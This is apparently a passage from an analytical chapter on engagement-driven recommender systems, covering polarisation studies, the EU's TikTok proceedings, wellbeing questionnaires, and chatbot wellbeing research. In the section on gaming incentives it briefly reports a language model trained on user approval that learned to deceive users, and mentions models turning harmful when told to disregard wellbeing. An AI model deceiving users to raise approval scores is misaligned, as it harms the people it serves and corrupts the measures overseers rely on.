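Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one of these factual claims in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in *PNAS*. They built a video site that looked and worked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments on it with nearly 9,000 participants. They altered more than 130,000 recommendations so that some participants could choose from a politically balanced selection, while others got a slanted one that imitated a filter bubble or a "rabbit hole", a sequence that leads deeper into one kind of content. They found only limited effects on participants' policy attitudes and no consistent sign of polarisation. They concluded that the burden of proof now lies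 with those who say algorithms polarise people.

The experiments do not settle the matter, because participants used the site only briefly and the chapter describes a gradual process. An average can also hide large changes in a few people, and even a sample of this size can miss small effects. Because the researchers created the bubbles, the experiments show how a bubble affects opinions but not how often YouTube produces one. The chapter's statement that instances of radicalisation exist is compatible with these findings. But it is a much weaker claim than the one in the scenario, since people can also reach extreme videos through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites.

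If recommendations have only small effects on political opinion, the chapter loses much of its case about society, which depends on them changing what large numbers of people believe. Its objections to autoplay, overuse and the student's lost lecture do not depend on politics. The argument from deception still partly holds, because a viewer who takes a fringe opinion for a popular one is mistaken even if their own opinion never changes, but it needs evidence that the feed creates that impression.

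### Clicks and stated preferences

Better support for Calvo's critique comes from a study of whether people want what engagement-based ranking shows them. Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed in early 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They recruited 806 users and collected posts from two versions of each person's timeline, one ranked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and one with the newest posts first. The users rated the posts themselves, so the researchers did not have to guess their preferences from clicks.

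Among the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Readers said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Across all subjects, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

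This is a measured example of the gap between engagement and value, which Calvo had mostly argued for in principle. The gap was moderate and concerned one kind of content, on a platform that has since changed a good deal. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may have reinforced echo chambers, because users tended to prefer posts from their own side. Following users' stated wishes could therefore narrow what they see, which is one of the harms blamed on engagement in the chapter.

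The overall preference for the algorithm's choices supports the best defence of engagement signals, that they are plentiful and often track value. Few viewers would fill in a questionnaire after each video, but they all leave a record of what they watched and for how long. That record covers new videos and people who never rate anything. It often reflects value because, for example, someone who searches for how to mend a tap and watches a video on it to the end has probably found it useful. Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may name the documentaries they feel they ought to watch. Engineers can also improve engagement signals, as YouTube did when it replaced view counts with watch time.

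This is a good reason to use engagement as evidence of what people value, but a weaker reason to make it the goal, because a system designed to maximise engagement will do so even where engagement is misleading. More clicks on an angry political post or a video at two in the morning may be a sign that something has gone wrong. A designer could reasonably keep using engagement as a signal and look for other evidence in those cases.

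### Proposals for better recommenders

Lav Varshney's proposal is the closest to Calvo's. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (2020), Varshney observed that many ethical frameworks for AI call for respect for human autonomy but that none had defined it precisely enough for an engineer to apply. Like Calvo, Varshney turned to SDT, and proposed building an operational definition from the methods its researchers have used for decades to measure autonomy in experiments. It is a position paper and does not test a recommender that uses such a definition. *Prediction Accuracy and Autonomy* (2022) takes up the same concern in a redesign of YouTube.

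In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues draw on work from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They collect a range of values that a recommender might serve and ask how designers could measure each one and build it into a product. Calvo starts from three needs that SDT holds to be universal, whereas Stray and colleagues treat the choice of values, and the trade-offs between them, as an open problem that the affected groups should help to settle. Their approach allows for more disagreement about what is good for people, but it gives an engineer less to start with.

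Another open problem on their list is how to design controls that people will use. This matters for the YouTube analysis, which counts settings for recommendation data as support for autonomy. Such settings support hardly anyone's autonomy if few viewers find them or if they have little effect. The same problem is now part of a legal case against TikTok.

### Addictive design and European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a commentary by the law firm Schjødt. By November 2026 the proceedings had produced two sets of preliminary findings about the design of TikTok's feed.

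The first, in February 2026, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), investigators thought that a constant supply of new videos could put users into an "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. They also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and said its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

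The second set, on 6 November, went further into how the feed works. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The regulators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, on subjects such as sadness and dieting, and argued that the harm came from repetition. In their tests, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants the feed to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want and to stop relying on viewing time.

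That demand would mean replacing the kind of signal that YouTube's Goodrow defended. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that this could reduce content that users dislike but may not get them out of a rabbit hole. For example, someone in distress may ask for sad videos.

The case does not contradict the experiments by Liu and colleagues, because it concerns mental health and chains of hundreds or thousands of videos, while the experiments studied political opinion over a short session. The evidence in the case is harder to judge. The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, but keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. TikTok may have better evidence. Martin also reports that the company had a control group of about 10% of its users, from whom it withheld changes meant to prevent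 repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with all other users would provide direct evidence about the harm, and outside researchers can seldom run a test on that scale.

TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, noted that in mid-November TikTok still had to respond formally and the Commission had not reached a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. Dittmer welcomes the case but criticises the law behind it, which relies on platforms' own risk reports and leaves regulators with the slow task of proving that those reports are inadequate.

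Two proposals would set more specific rules. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, it would require services to let users switch off features if their makers intended them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that they would, so a regulator would not have to prove intent. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

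The Digital Fairness Act would also state that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Under consumer law, a trader's practice can be unfair if it distorts such decisions, which people usually think of as purchases. With this wording, a design that manipulates someone into watching another hour of free videos could count as unfair even though they have bought nothing.

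The off switch has the same weakness as YouTube's autoplay setting, because the feature keeps running until the user turns it off. Dittmer wants platforms to make the safer design the default and would end infinite scrolling and autoplay altogether. Ending them would do more for people who never open the settings, but it would also take autoplay away from people who use it to play music while cooking. Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), neither had taken a position when the Commission published it, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

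## Measuring wellbeing instead of engagement

If TikTok has to stop relying on viewing time, it will need another way to judge its feed. Calvo proposes using questionnaires from psychology to ask users whether a design satisfies their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. In their 2018 paper on METUX, Peters and colleagues offered measures for each of the model's six spheres.

### A questionnaire for each sphere

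| Sphere | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | ACTA (new) | Whether people take up the product willingly or under pressure, and whether they expect to manage it |
| Interface | TENS-Interface (new) | Need satisfaction while using the controls and display |
| Task | TENS-Task (new) | Need satisfaction during one task, such as counting steps |
| Behaviour | Existing questionnaires for particular activities, such as the PNSES for exercise | Need satisfaction in the activity, alongside results such as weight loss |
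| Life | TENS-Life (new), or general scales of need satisfaction and wellbeing | Effects on the user's life as a whole |
| Society | Population measures such as the Flourishing Scale | The wellbeing of everyone, including non-users |

The interface and task questionnaires adapt an older one that predicts how much players enjoy a video game. TENS-Life matters most to Calvo's critique. One of its items reads "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". A server log also records time, but this item lets users judge it by their own standard. Someone who watches for twenty minutes may agree with the statement while someone who watches for three hours disagrees.

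TENS-Life relies on users to judge how the technology has affected their lives, which they may get wrong. Designers can avoid this by giving people a general wellbeing scale before they start using the technology and again later. Peters and colleagues suggest doing so at three, six and twelve months. But a general scale will miss the effect of a minor product. Their example is an egg timer, which can make someone a more confident cook without changing how satisfied they are with life.

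Peters and colleagues also want motivation and engagement, the M and E in METUX, and note that researchers have used SDT to help game designers hold players' interest. But they object to treating engagement as the final goal.

They also call the three needs "always safe targets for design", because nobody wishes they felt less willing or less capable. This is too optimistic when applied to any single sphere, as their own example of the absorbing game shows. A designer who measures need satisfaction only at the interface may therefore make the same decision as one who measures minutes of use.

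### A worked comparison

Suppose a company makes an app for learning Spanish. Version A sends one reminder a day. Version B adds a streak, a count of consecutive study days that resets to zero after a missed day, and sends alerts when a streak is about to end. The company randomly assigns 1,000 users to each version and surveys them after eight weeks. The figures below are invented, and the need-satisfaction scores run from 1 to 5.

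| Measure (invented figures) | Version A | Version B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 18 | 27 | B |
| Need satisfaction, interface | 3.9 | 4.1 | B |
| Autonomy in life | 3.9 | 3.2 | A |
| Competence in life | 3.7 | 3.8 | B |
| Relatedness in life | 3.6 | 3.5 | A |
| Need satisfaction in life, average | 3.73 | 3.50 | A |

A team that aims to maximise minutes of use would release version B, which increases use by half. Version B also scores better on the interface questionnaire. Version A scores better only on the life questionnaire, because users of version B feel slightly more competent but much less autonomous. The company should therefore examine the streak and the alerts before changing the lessons. It could test a third version with a count of total days studied that never resets.

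The survey also needs enough answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* people each is 0.8 × √(2/*n*). With 1,000 answers for each version, this is about 0.04, so a gap of 0.23 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 answers each, the standard error is 0.16, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. The app records minutes automatically for every user, but a questionnaire only measures those who reply, and people who gave up on the app in annoyance may not.

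### Fitness trackers in two schools

Kerner and Goodyear (2017), in *The motivational impact of wearable healthy lifestyle technologies*, used measures of this kind to study Fitbit wristbands. They gave the wristbands to pupils aged 13 and 14 at two British schools, and 84 pupils completed questionnaires before and after eight weeks. One of these was a version of the exercise questionnaire that METUX recommends for the behaviour sphere.

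Kerner and Goodyear expected the Fitbit to help. It vibrates when the wearer reaches 10,000 steps and awards badges, which could make pupils feel competent. Pupils could change their targets and choose their own activities, which could support autonomy, and message and challenge friends, which could support relatedness. But need satisfaction and autonomous motivation both fell significantly, and more pupils gave answers that reflected no motivation to be active. This is a good argument for measuring a device's effects, because a designer judging by its features would have predicted the opposite.

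The study can't show that the Fitbits caused the decline, because every pupil wore one and there was no comparison group. The cause might have been the time of year or something else at school. *Health wearables in adolescents*, a later study by Kerner, Burrows and McGrane, followed pupils aged 14 and 15 for five weeks. Their autonomous motivation also fell, but not significantly. They did significantly less moderate to vigorous exercise, yet they became more satisfied with their bodies. Anyone judging the device on these results would have to decide whether exercise or body satisfaction mattered more.

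### From principle to practice

The IEEE's 2017 guidelines included a principle of using established wellbeing metrics, which offered one way to bring wellbeing measurement into engineering practice. Calvo and Peters described the guidelines as recommendations open to public comment, which professional organisations and accreditation boards would put into effect once the IEEE had adopted them. The principle did not specify when in a project engineers should measure wellbeing.

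In *Responsible AI* (2020), Peters, Vold and colleagues, including Calvo, proposed adding work on wellbeing and ethics to each phase of a standard design process: researching users' lives, analysing the findings, generating ideas, and building and testing prototypes. They also added a phase of evaluation after launch, which matters most for engagement because a habit that takes months to form will not appear in an afternoon of prototype testing.

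They kept ethics separate because measuring wellbeing does not determine whose wellbeing should count. A self-driving car may improve a blind passenger's life but put a taxi driver out of work. Psychologists can measure both effects, but weighing one against the other requires an argument about justice.

Peters, Vold and colleagues tried out part of the process for a company that offered therapy by text message. They reviewed the literature and produced ten recommendations. One was to be open about business models, since income from advertisers, insurers or employers can conflict with patients' interests. The work was an expert analysis for the research phase and did not measure whether patients fared better as a result.

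Peters (2021), in *Wellbeing supportive design*, turned SDT research into 14 rules of thumb and 28 strategies for applying them. For example, designers should explain why a system makes a request, offer choices that users value, and give feedback on progress without grading the person. Rewards should also inform people rather than pressure them, a rule that would count against the streak in the Spanish app. Two outside researchers reviewed the rules, but Peters did not test whether products that follow them improve wellbeing.

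Calvo and Peters acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. The METUX paper calls its new questionnaires "initial iterations" that need more thorough validation, and Peters, Vold and colleagues wrote that their contribution went "only a very small way" towards what engineering needs. The case for measuring need satisfaction is therefore stronger than the case for any particular method of increasing it.

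### Culture, circumstance and responsibility

In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, Docherty and Biega (2022) agree with Calvo that engagement is a poor proxy for wellbeing. They took eight criteria from a common test for internet addiction and asked whether each would leave a trace in a platform's usage data. Needing more and more time online and repeatedly trying to cut down were the only two likely to do so. The platform cannot observe the others, such as lying to one's family or risking a job.

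Calvo and Peters doubt that any measure of wellbeing can apply to everyone. Ideas of a good life differ between cultures, and some traditions give duty and social harmony more weight than a person's own satisfaction. Calvo and Peters report that early readers found a Western bias in a draft of the IEEE's guidelines, and that the organisation recruited a more diverse panel. Burr, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, call METUX the most comprehensive framework to date for evaluating digital wellbeing, but note that no theory of wellbeing is generally accepted. They add that a design for people with dementia will differ greatly from one for healthy children.

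Peters replies that the three needs are universal, although people meet and value them in different ways. Cross-cultural studies support this. For example, daily family duties could satisfy relatedness in one country but feel like a burden in another. Even if the needs are universal, a given questionnaire may not work equally well in both places, so a company would have to check its translations and would be unwise to rank countries by their scores.

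Docherty and Biega also worry that treating wellbeing as something individuals have or lack lets a platform blame unhappy users for managing their time badly. This view also leaves out poverty, discrimination and bad housing, which affect how people feel and how they use technology. This is a fair criticism of screen-time dashboards. It applies less to a randomised comparison like the one with the Spanish app, because people with money troubles will be spread about evenly across both versions. The difference can therefore be attributed to the design rather than to those troubles, although the comparison doesn't measure how much of users' unhappiness comes from problems such as paying rent.

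Docherty and Biega's warning about privacy is harder to answer. To judge wellbeing accurately, a platform might want to know its users' moods, relationships and jobs, and an advertiser would pay well for a list of lonely people. Voluntary surveys of a sample of users would reduce the risk if the answers were kept from the advertising business. Docherty and Biega prefer to have users help decide what "well" means, though they recognise that this gives people more work they didn't ask for.

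### What counts as a good score

Villalobos-Zúñiga (2020), in *A review of Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, welcomed METUX but wanted more guidance on how to build an interface that supports the needs and how to interpret the scores. Peters's rules of thumb address the first request, but interpreting the scores remains a problem. In the invented example, version A scores 3.73 for need satisfaction in life, and METUX provides no way to judge whether 3.73 is good or whether a gap of 0.23 justifies giving up a third of version B's minutes.

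Psychologists have already proposed one precise threshold for wellbeing, and it was strongly criticised. In their 2015 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Calvo, Peters and D'Mello cited a 2005 paper by Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada to support the claim that negative emotions are an important part of lasting wellbeing. Fredrickson and Losada had used equations from fluid dynamics to calculate that people need at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one to flourish. In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) found no justification for using the equations and many errors in how the paper applied them. They called the claim to have found this minimum ratio "entirely unfounded".

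Fredrickson and Losada then formally withdrew the mathematical model and its predictions in 2013, as Retraction Watch reported in *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*. The 2015 article cited the paper without mentioning this correction. Fredrickson maintained that other evidence still linked higher ratios of positive to negative emotion, within bounds, to better mental health. But that evidence mainly favours positive emotions and gives little support to the claim about negative ones, which needed a better source. The METUX questionnaires do not use the ratio, so the error doesn't affect them.

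### Gaming, incentives and paternalism

Any measure that people are rewarded for improving can lose its value. A company could raise its scores by surveying users just after they finish a lesson, or by leaving out those who have quit. Software trained to raise questionnaire scores might learn to deceive users without anyone intending it, as did the language model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on users' approval. It would be safer to use the questionnaires only to evaluate finished designs, and to have someone other than the product team run them. Users can also feel autonomous when they are not, so the questionnaires cannot replace an examination of the system itself.

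A company may also not want to find out. Peters concedes that a genuine interest in users' autonomy "may not always align with all business models". The METUX paper offers companies the prospect of more engagement, which is persuasive as long as need satisfaction and use rise together. In the Spanish example they diverge, and a company that sells advertising by the minute would lose money by choosing version A. Better questionnaires cannot change that, so in these cases Calvo's proposal depends on regulation, impact assessment or a different source of income.

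The charge of paternalism is easier to answer. In TENS-Life, users judge their time against what they feel they should spend, not against a prescribed amount. But a company that withdraws version B because of an average still decides for everyone, including people who enjoy streaks. It could instead make version A the default and let users turn the streak on, which fits the 2015 article's emphasis on user control.

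### Chatbots

Other researchers have begun to study how general-purpose chatbots affect their users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

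People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. A company that measured success by daily use would have counted them among its best results. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Among the assigned conditions, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce dependence, so whether they seem better or worse also depends on which outcome is measured.

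In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a statement of its aims published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. This is close to what Calvo asks of designers. But OpenAI said it also looked at whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, and someone may come back every day because of dependence as well as usefulness. The statement gave no results on users' wellbeing.

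In November 2025, the group Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, which tests language models on 800 situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It scores the replies against principles that include respect for the user's attention. The models did better when instructed to put wellbeing first, but most became harmful when told to disregard it. So a chatbot's effect on wellbeing depends partly on the instructions it gets from the company that deploys it.

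HumaneBench scores a model's replies but does not track how they affect the user. A reply can look considerate even if it is one of fifty the user receives that evening. To find out whether a chatbot is good for its users, a company would have to randomly assign them to different versions and ask about their lives some months later. Fang and co-authors did part of this, but their trial lasted only four weeks and did not measure the three needs Calvo relies on.
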